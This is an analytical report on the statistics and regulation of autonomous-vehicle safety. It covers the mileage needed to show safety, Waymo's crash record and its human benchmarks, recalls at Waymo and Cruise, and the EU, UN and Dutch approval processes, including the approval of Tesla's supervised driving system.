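The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this probability 5 percent. That gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so

upper limit on r (95% confidence) ≈ 3 / n.

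A million miles without an event rule out only event rates above three per million miles, at 95 percent confidence. By the same arithmetic, a fleet has to drive three million miles to have a 95 percent chance of meeting a triggering condition that occurs once in a million miles.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to American road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its own rate is no higher, a fleet needs

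3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because it is enough only if there are no deaths. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet with half the human rate would average 1.5 and have only a 22 percent chance of finishing without any. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

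Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers usually takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose true death rate is 20 percent lower needs about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. Chance alone easily moves a count of 99 up or down by 10, so a gap of 25 is only just large enough. Over 275 million miles, the averages would be 3.0 and 2.4 deaths, which are too close to tell apart. Demonstrating a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

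Demonstrating an improvement takes fewer miles if the improvement is large or the events are common. A fleet that cuts deaths by 80 percent could probably demonstrate some improvement within about 600 million miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20 percent reduction in injuries.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish a car's safety by test driving alone before they release it. That is still true, but a company can keep collecting driving data after the release, and one company has now driven enough miles for its record to be informative.

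### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs a taxi service with Level 4 cars. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 183 instead of 1,024.

The figure of 1,024 is an estimate. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They weight the districts by how much Waymo drives in each, because crash rates vary greatly by location. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. They also correct for injury crashes not reported to police, which make up 32 percent of all injury crashes according to a federal study.

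The table covers most types of injury crash, regardless of fault. The 95 percent ranges follow from the counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human estimate is exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
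| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Chance can't explain any of these reductions. The smallest is for rear-end crashes, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

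The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths alone. Its published rates imply about three crashes involving death or serious injury, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 95 percent (range 85 to 99). If none of the three had been fatal, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at 3 / 271.3 million miles, or 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is almost exactly the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. The record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries, but it only suggests that they cause fewer deaths.

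### Checking the human benchmark

The 82 percent reduction in injury crashes depends partly on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, human drivers would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74 percent. Waymo's method applies no such correction to crashes in which an airbag deploys, and those also fell by 82 percent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions that companies must file with NHTSA after a crash and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A scraped undercarriage, for example, would not count. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, they found 64 such crashes for Waymo, 68 percent fewer than for human drivers in the same places. With 64 crashes,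 the 95 percent range for that reduction is roughly 59 to 75 percent. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40 percent less often, which fits the pattern in the table.

The results vary by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures can both be right because IIHS includes crashes without injuries, covers an earlier period and uses a different benchmark. But these differences are a good reason not to treat 82 percent as a fixed property of the car.

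Another objection is that many of Waymo's cars are empty, so they have fewer people to injure even if they crash just as often. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes in the federal data involved a car without passengers. In the crashes Jang compared, somebody was injured in 28 percent of the driverless ones and 66 percent of the human ones. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human crashes. This comparison covers how severe crashes are, not how often they happen, and it includes only 80 driverless crashes with passengers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, which is a strong reply given the 82 percent reduction in airbag crashes.

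The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. The newer age of Waymo's cars explains very little of its advantage. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

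All of these comparisons rely on Waymo's own crash descriptions and mileage figures. Jang used a language model to read such descriptions, and it identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the damage data showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Jang attributes this to the way operators describe their crashes. The human readers at IIHS may have done better, but they worked from the same kind of text. Other operators publish no driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

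### Failures without a crash

In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service after its cars drove into construction zones, and it later issued a recall. The cars had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo gradually restored the service from late July. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in another 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

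On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

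Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so these incidents would add nothing to its count of injury crashes, and the published comparison leaves out freeways in any case. Yet people work on foot in closed lanes, and 11 entries without an injury are compatible with a risk of up to 24 percent per entry. The regulator and the company's statistics can both be right, because a car can crash much less often than people do and still respond dangerously to a particular situation that most drivers handle easily.

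Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no final remedy for it yet and is keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

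Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo changed the software in late 2025, but most of the known violations happened after the company said it had deployed the change, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that remedy had failed. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

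The most serious failure of this kind involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but the software had not detected the person under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars.

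In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. By the formula above, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95 percent chance of encountering the problem at least once. Cruise had driven only a few million miles without a human on board, so its crash rate could not have revealed the problem. An analyst might have found it without road data by asking what the car should do after hitting a person.

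### Miles with a supervising driver

Companies often have far more mileage from driver assistance systems than from driverless cars, but this mileage is much harder to interpret. Consider two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistake by the system | Every 10,000 miles | Every 100,000 miles |
| Share of mistakes the driver catches | 99% | 90% |
| Crashes with a driver | One per million miles | One per million miles |
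| Crashes without a driver | One per 10,000 miles | One per 100,000 miles |

The two crash records look the same, but System A is ten times as dangerous without its driver. System B's drivers may even be less attentive, because the system makes fewer mistakes. Counting how often drivers intervene helps to distinguish the two systems, but drivers sometimes intervene when the system would have avoided a crash anyway, and sometimes fail to intervene when they need to, as the operator in Tempe did.

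All the mileage of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has this problem, because the system is driver assistance despite its name. The Dutch vehicle authority faced the same problem when interpreting Tesla's data.

NHTSA's investigations of Tesla have focused on particular failures instead of overall crash rates. In October 2024, the agency opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In October 2025, it opened another investigation, of about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the older Autopilot system's checks on inattentive drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA began examining whether that recall was adequate, because crashes had continued.

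An open investigation is not a finding of a defect, and four crashes among millions of cars don't show whether Tesla's system is safer than an unassisted driver. But low sun and fog are the kinds of triggering condition that engineers are meant to look for under ISO 21448, and a good overall crash rate would not make a failure to handle them acceptable.

### What a good record covers

Waymo's crash record reflects the whole service, including the perception networks, the planner, several kinds of sensor, maps, maintenance, remote staff who advise the cars, and the company's choice of where to operate. If the camera network missed one pedestrian in 100 but the lidar detected nearly all of the pedestrians it missed, the record could still be excellent. Another manufacturer therefore couldn't use Waymo's miles as evidence that the same camera network would be safe in a car without lidar. The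 record is good evidence for the top claim in a safety case for Waymo's service, but it doesn't establish a miss rate for any learned component.

The record is also limited to certain places. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the 271 million miles contain almost no evidence about snow. Similarly, a good record on city streets did not predict how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane.

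Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using its own approval process and safety case rather than the comparison with human drivers. It later uses the driving record to check whether that process works.

### Carrying evidence to the next version

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo combines all versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. More than a third of its miles were driven in the first half of 2026, so the total is weighted towards recent software.

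Combining data from different software versions can still hide a bad release. Waymo drives almost four million miles a week. If a new version had injury crashes at the same rate as human drivers, it would have about 15 in its first week instead of the usual three, which the company should notice quickly. But the cumulative reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 82 to 81 percent, so outsiders looking at that figure would not notice the problem.

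For rarer events, the company can't notice quickly either. To show that a release has fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without one, or nearly four weeks of driving by the whole fleet. To show the same for deaths, it would need about 70 weeks without one, and it is unlikely to leave the software unchanged for that long.

Engineers could count each mile driven by an old version as a fraction of a mile driven by the new one. Suppose the old version drove 100 million miles without a certain kind of crash and the new version has driven 5 million, also without one. If old miles count fully, the upper limit on the crash rate is 3 per 105 million miles. If they don't count, it is 3 per 5 million, 21 times higher. If each old mile counts as a tenth of a new one, it is 3 per 15 million. Insurers use a related method, credibility weighting, to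 combine a customer's short record with that of a larger group, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* considers it for driverless cars that move to new areas. The right fraction is hard to choose. A carmaker could estimate it from how much crash rates differed between earlier versions, but only if each version had driven far enough, and a retrained network might be the first to fail in some new way.

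Another method starts with how confident engineers were that the cars were safe before they drove. A researcher in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a system safety mailing list discussion, considers this more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's calculation because nobody would put a car on the road without earlier evidence of its safety. Suppose testing and analysis make engineers 90 percent confident that a new version causes at most one death per billion miles. Suppose also that if they are wrong, the rate is one per 10 million miles. By Bayes' theorem, 30 million miles without a death would raise their confidence to 99.4 percent.

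The engineers need far fewer than 275 million miles because they had most of their confidence from the start. The result also depends on how high the death rate would be if they were wrong. If it would be one death per 100 million miles, the same 30 million miles raise their confidence only to 92 percent. The researcher and his colleagues have extended the method to cover changes in the car or its use, but he warns that strong claims are still hard to prove.

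Developers can also run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives. If the two choose nearly the same action in 999,000 of a million situations, engineers can focus on the other 1,000. But once the new version acts differently, the recording no longer shows how other people would have reacted, so the rest of the comparison depends on a simulator. The recordings must also include the rare situations that matter.

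Counting encounters is a better test of a specific repair than counting miles. If cars used to pass one in 50 stopped school buses illegally, 150 encounters without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen. A large fleet could collect these quickly, and a single violation would give the company reason to recheck the repair long before any change appeared in its crash rate.

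## How regulators approve driving systems built on neural networks, 2022 to 2026

An authority that approves a driving system before sale has to decide without a record like Waymo's. If the system has a separate stop-sign detector, the authority could ask for the kind of evidence ISO/PAS 8800 calls for about that component. But in some of the newest systems, a single network turns camera images into a path, so there is no separate detector to assess. European and UN regulators mostly avoid this problem by judging how the whole car behaves and how the manufacturer manages safety.

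### A path without a list of objects

Engineers can require a separate pedestrian detector to report 999 of 1,000 pedestrians, and test it on images. An end-to-end network might output only ten positions for the car to reach over the next three seconds. If these positions bring the car to a stop in front of a pedestrian, the network may have responded to her, to a red light behind her, or to brake lights in the next lane. The car is right to stop in each case, but if the network responded only to the red light or the brake lights, the car would not stop for her on an empty road.

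Much of a component-level safety argument can't be applied to an end-to-end network. In the first stage of AMLAS, the York assurance method, the vehicle's engineers could give the network only one requirement, to drive safely. The training examples are often recorded drives, in which the right answer is whatever the human driver did next. Nobody has marked the pedestrians in them, so a reviewer can't simply count the wheelchair users. Investigators could see from Uber's logs how the software had classified the woman in Tempe, but an end-to-end network's logs might contain only images and planned paths.

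Developers can still check the driving itself by running the network through simulated or recorded scenes and counting collisions and traffic violations. In their safety case scheme for an end-to-end system, Chen and colleagues also examine every step of the system's development. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but neither replaces a miss rate for pedestrians. BMW's engineers avoided a great deal of testing by testing three sensor channels separately and combining the results, which isn't possible with a single network.

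Some developers also train the network to output a list of objects alongside the path. This helps engineers find errors, but the path need not depend on the list, so the network could list a pedestrian and still output a path that hits her. Engineers can test for this by removing the pedestrian from a scene. If the car still stops, she was not the reason it stopped. They can also add an independent checker with its own perception system.

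### The EU's rules for the car's behaviour

In August 2022, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* set requirements for the type approval of fully automated vehicles. Before later amendments, it covered vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking.

Its performance requirements concern what the car does. For a pedestrian who steps into the car's path, the minimum time to collision at which the car must still avoid hitting her is

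v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the car's speed, β its maximum deceleration (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), ρ the 0.1 seconds it may take to start braking, and τ the 0.3 seconds until the brakes reach full force. At 50 km/h this gives

1.16 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds, or 19.5 metres.

The car therefore has to stop for the pedestrian at 30 metres, provided she was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before she stepped out. The regulation applies these limits "independently of environmental conditions". Read literally, that includes ice. No ordinary car can brake at 6 metres per second squared on ice, so a manufacturer would have to exclude icy roads from the operational design domain (ODD).

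A separate rule requires the car to avoid unobstructed pedestrians who cross at up to 5 km/h, but only if the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. Uber's car was doing about 69 km/h when its software recognised the emergency, so this rule would not have applied. However, the regulation requires a car to cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical situations in its ODD, and it lists pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk among its examples of what to analyse, so Uber's developers would have had difficulty leaving them out.

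An end-to-end network could meet all these requirements. The application form asks for an outline of the software architecture, such as a block diagram, which for an end-to-end system might be largely one block. But a few requirements call for outputs other than a path. The car must recognise rain, snow, fog, poor light and missing lane markings so that it can stop when it reaches the edge of its ODD, and it must diagnose its own faults. Developers can specify and test these outputs separately, but they then face the same difficulty as the developers of the stop-sign detector, who would have to measure fog from a moving car.

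### What the authority examines

The authority's assessment has five parts: the traffic scenarios, the car's safety concept together with the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, the credibility of simulations, and the system for reporting problems after sale. It covers the kinds of hazard that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 deal with separately.

The authority uses "targeted spot checks and tests" to verify that the safety argument meets the requirements and that the manufacturer follows the processes it describes. It doesn't redo the manufacturer's analysis. If the authority is satisfied, the remaining risk counts as acceptable for putting the vehicle into service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

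A risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer has to turn this threshold into acceptance criteria. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation and allows other metrics.

Road testing alone could not demonstrate that figure before approval, because it would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles driving day and night. Developers need to argue instead from how often dangerous situations occur and how often the car fails in them. Suppose that a vehicle meets a pedestrian who steps out dangerously once in 100 hours, and that every failure to respond is fatal. The car may then fail in at most one of 100,000 such encounters, even if no other situation causes a death. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 encounters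 without a failure. Simulators can supply that many, so their credibility matters greatly.

### The UN rules of 2026

The UN vehicle forum's new rules use the same general approach. Its global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 26, falls under the 1998 agreement. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, reports in *ADS* (2026) that the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and others approved the regulation by consensus on 24 June 2026, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. UN Regulation No. 185 contains parallel requirements for members of the 1958 agreement.

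Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the text on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

Both sets of rules put four main duties on the manufacturer:

- It must run a safety management system, which auditors examine, for the whole life of the driving system.
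- It must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its test environments are credible.
- It must submit a safety case for the complete driving task.
- It must monitor the cars after sale and report on their performance.

The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026). A late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to UNECE. For example, a manufacturer might have to state that its simulated fog has been compared with real images only at visibilities of 300 metres or more.

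The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a co-chair of the group that drafted them, cited in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits neural networks, for which nobody has a good list of sufficient tests. It also makes approvals depend heavily on the assessor, as with UL 4600.

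None of these duties is specific to learned components. The draft did include a statement on the use of AI, and two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, submitted a paper to clarify it, *ADS* (2025). But when American regulators asked for comments on the draft, the main parts they listed concerned the driving task, users, management, testing, the safety case and monitoring. A manufacturer has to argue that the car is safe, whether its software consists of written rules or a single network.

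### The work left to the guidance

Much therefore depends on a guidance document that the drafting group is still revising. It explains the rules without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summaries of proposals for the guidance show how the group is handling some of the evidence problems.

The European Commission proposed that manufacturers judge test coverage by the operating environment, required driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules together. According to a footnote in the proposal, none of these can robustly document coverage alone. Combining them is sensible, but it doesn't show whether a network is sensitive to something people wouldn't list, such as a coat the same colour as a wall.

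Another Commission proposal encourages manufacturers to calculate how many participants they need for tests with people, but a revised explanation of fallback tests dropped references to user numbers and statistical methods. The manufacturer would instead explain why it chose the scenarios and say how many it used. A regulator could still ask for a calculation, but one that doesn't might accept far too few tests.

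SAE International proposed guidance that would require a manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during testing and, if the driving system contributed, to provide evidence before approval that it had dealt with the cause. For Uber's software, the root cause could have been the discarded tracking history. For an end-to-end network, engineers might find nothing more specific than a lack of similar training examples. They can add such examples and confirm that the new network avoids the crash, but this is weaker evidence of a repair than correcting a line of code.

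The assessor can also run confirmatory tests, on a track or in simulation, and may choose conditions outside the ODD. For example, the assessor could check whether a car not meant to drive in heavy fog detects the fog and stops.

### A competent and careful driver

An automated car must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. According to UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers must explain how they determine and apply this threshold, and no method is presumed better than another.

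The threshold is probably stricter than a comparison with the average driver, but nobody knows how often careful drivers crash. A manufacturer could instead define a model driver. If this driver takes one second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, it needs 22 metres. The assumed reaction time therefore determines whether the car has to stop for a pedestrian 24 metres away. Both model drivers would fail the EU's 2022 limit of 19.5 metres.

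A reaction-time model also leaves out the anticipation that makes a driver careful. A careful driver who sees a ball roll out from between parked cars slows down before any child appears. A network could have excellent reactions but never slow down in anticipation, and a test that begins when the child steps out would not reveal this weakness.

Under the 1958 agreement, other countries accept one country's approval without repeating the assessment. According to UNECE, Switzerland asked whether one of the draft's provisions on the powers of authorities also applied to countries receiving an approval, and the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A mistake by one assessor could therefore affect many countries. The drafting group has listed a review of mutual recognition as future work.

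### The United States and China

The American vote for the global regulation did not change American law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that signed the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a new regulation. A country that decides it can't has to explain why in writing.

For now, American manufacturers still certify their own vehicles under the existing federal standards. Many of those standards assume a human driver, and *Technical Translation Research* (NHTSA, 2025) describes the agency's study of how 81 of them apply to automated and other unusual vehicles. NHTSA learns about many problems only after vehicles are sold. Companies must report certain incidents involving automated driving systems and Level 2 assistance, and NHTSA (2026) has asked to extend this requirement for three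 years in a lighter form.

China combines the UN approach with more detailed national rules. Its delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the global draft and adds further provisions, according to UNECE's record. Detailed provisions leave less to an assessor's judgement. But if they include fixed tests, developers can collect training data for exactly those tests, and a good result is then weaker evidence of how the system performs in other situations. An authority can reduce this problem by changing the positions, speeds and lighting in the tests without telling the developer in advance.

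### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a driver assistance system on 10 April 2026. The rules for automated driving don't apply to it, because the driver remains responsible. Tesla described version 12 of its American software as a single end-to-end network, but RDW says the European and American versions differ and are not directly comparable.

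UN Regulation No. 171 has covered driver control assistance systems since September 2024 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that Tesla's system does not fully comply with it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, therefore used Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, which exempts new technology that provides an equivalent level of safety. Under older European Commission guidelines on using this exemption for automated vehicles, the authority should explain which requirements the vehicle can't meet and what safety measures compensate.

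RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives the amount of evidence but not the results. The last column of the table uses the rule of three from the previous section, at 95 percent confidence.

| Evidence | Amount | Limit if the event never occurred |
|---|---|---|
| RDW's test runs | More than 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 runs |
| Testing on tracks and public roads | More than 3,000 hours | 1 per 1,000 hours |
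| Driving in Europe with the system, before approval | 1.8 million km | 1 per 600,000 km |
| Driving in the Netherlands after approval | About 24 million km | 1 per 8 million km |

The tests included busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also compared the European driving data with data from recent Teslas without the system, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. This examination could reveal frequent problems such as poor lane keeping, but it is much too small to measure injury rates. At the American rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average less than one reported injury in 1.8 million kilometres.

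The 24 million kilometres are more informative, because human drivers would average about 11 reported injuries over that distance at the same rates. RDW reports no "relevant incidents", but its explanation does not define the term or specify whether the system was driving the whole time. As with all supervised driving, the result also reflects the drivers' corrections.

RDW's safety claim depends on those drivers. The car monitors whether they are looking at the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel, though they don't have to hold it. It warns inattentive drivers and eventually locks them out of the system for a time. In April, RDW wrote that this strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In its June explanation, RDW wrote "at least as safe" instead. Neither statement is about how often the network makes mistakes or how the system compares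 with unassisted driving.

This is a defensible basis for approving driver assistance, since a supervising driver is part of the design. But watching a driver's eyes can't show that the driver will notice an error in time. The pedestrian at 30 metres leaves the driver only 1.3 seconds to react, and a driver who trusts the system may spend part of that time waiting to see whether it responds.

### The safety council's objections

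In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, sent RDW nine questions. ETSC asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond the automatic braking and lane keeping that EU law already requires. According to ETSC, research has found no convincing evidence of this. ETSC also asked how well the driver monitoring detects a phone in the driver's hand, how much longer hands-off drivers take to react, and whether RDW had tested the system at night.

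The explanation RDW published in June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament, answers only some of this. It describes the test conditions and the monitoring after sale, for which RDW now requires monthly instead of yearly reports. It gives no error rates for the driver monitoring and does not mention night driving. RDW says it can't always provide details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval.

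Some secrecy is reasonable, because competitors could learn from Tesla's software design. The case for withholding the number of failed test runs or the monitoring's miss rate seems weaker. Outsiders need those figures to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as they could with SMIRK, the Swedish research system.

ETSC also asked how RDW had taken account of the American investigations into red-light violations and poor visibility. RDW's point that the American and European versions are not comparable is a partial answer, since a fault in one need not exist in the other. But if the versions differ that much, Tesla's billions of American miles would be little evidence that the European one is safe.

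ETSC's concern about drivers relying too much on the system is harder to address with a test programme. ETSC cited two fatal American crashes that the NTSB attributed partly to overreliance on driver assistance. A customer who has seen no errors for three months may stop looking for them, unlike a professional tester, who knows to look.

### The vote in Brussels

Lithuania was the first member state to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia (ETSC, *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, 2026). By December, about a dozen member states had recognised it. Most were small, and Italy was the most populous.

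Approval for the whole EU requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. After two meetings without a vote, the responsible committee postponed its next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). France first opposed Tesla's system, then announced its own tests, and said on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi reports that the national approvals lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

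In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objected that "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could decide the matter. But during the process, pressure from France, Germany and others led Tesla to tighten the driver monitoring and rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

Tesla also reduced how far drivers can set the system above the speed limit, from 50 percent to 10 percent. In a 50 km/h zone, this lowered the maximum from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. At 75 km/h a car needs 27 metres to stop, which would leave 0.14 seconds to react to the pedestrian at 30 metres. At 55 km/h, there is one second. Other governments obtained this change after RDW had approved the system, and it required no knowledge of the network.

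According to Jakobi, a letter from the Commission indicates that all parties think further technical changes are needed before approval, and the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. The version the member states vote on will therefore differ from the one RDW tested before April.

### Approving an update

UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a process for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects anything covered by a type approval. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval or grant a new one. The EU's 2022 regulation adds an identification number for approved driving software. The car has to record the software version with every logged event, so investigators can identify which network was in use.

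UN experts took the view in 2022 that a new version of AI-based software needs approval if it is relevant to type approval (UNECE, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*). A network that kept learning in customers' cars would constantly produce new versions, so in practice the manufacturer has to freeze the weights and release updates in batches.

It is hard to decide how much testing to repeat after a neural network is retrained. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a change to the parking function doesn't affect the braking code. An end-to-end network has no such boundaries, so retraining it to recognise stopped school buses could change how it responds to pedestrians. Repeating 3,000 hours of tests would occupy five cars for 75 eight-hour days. The EU regulation allows authorities and manufacturers to avoid duplicate tests where possible, but leaves them to decide which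 earlier results are still valid. The UN drafting group lists "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects it still has to discuss.

A reasonable compromise would be to run each new version through a large fixed set of recorded and simulated scenes, then repeat the road tests for the situations in which its behaviour changed. The authority would also need some scenes that the manufacturer has never seen, because developers could otherwise train the network on the whole set.

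### A continuing experiment?

Magnus Eriksson argued in 2026 that approval has become a continuing experiment on public roads. Some of the evidence does arrive after approval. Under the EU's 2022 regulation, a manufacturer that departs from the scenario parameters has to support its assumptions with data from cars in use. RDW collects monthly reports, and France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads.

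Regulators have always watched cars after sale and ordered recalls, and no test programme before sale finds every fault. But a larger share of the evidence has to come from the road for a frequently retrained network than for a conventional brake controller, which has a specification that engineers can check before sale and doesn't change substantially every few months. RDW did examine Tesla's system for more than 18 months before any Dutch customer could use it, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the authority simply let the public do the testing.

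Calling this an experiment is too generous in one respect, because a good experiment has a comparison group, an outcome defined in advance, a stopping rule and published results. The pedestrians around the cars, unlike the drivers, also haven't chosen to take part. RDW did compare Teslas with and without the system before approval, and it can intervene if the monthly data are bad, but its public explanation includes no threshold for intervening and no definition of a relevant incident.

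Regulators could make the release of an update a better experiment by having a randomly chosen half of the cars receive it first. Suppose that 40,000 cars drive 12 million kilometres a month in total, so that each half drives about 6 million. If drivers of the old version have to prevent a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 kilometres, they will do so about 600 times a month. A new version that is 20 percent worse would produce about 720 cases, and that difference is more than three times what chance would typically cause. The authority could then stop the update before the other half received it. A 20 percent increase in deaths would go unnoticed, because both halves would probably have none.
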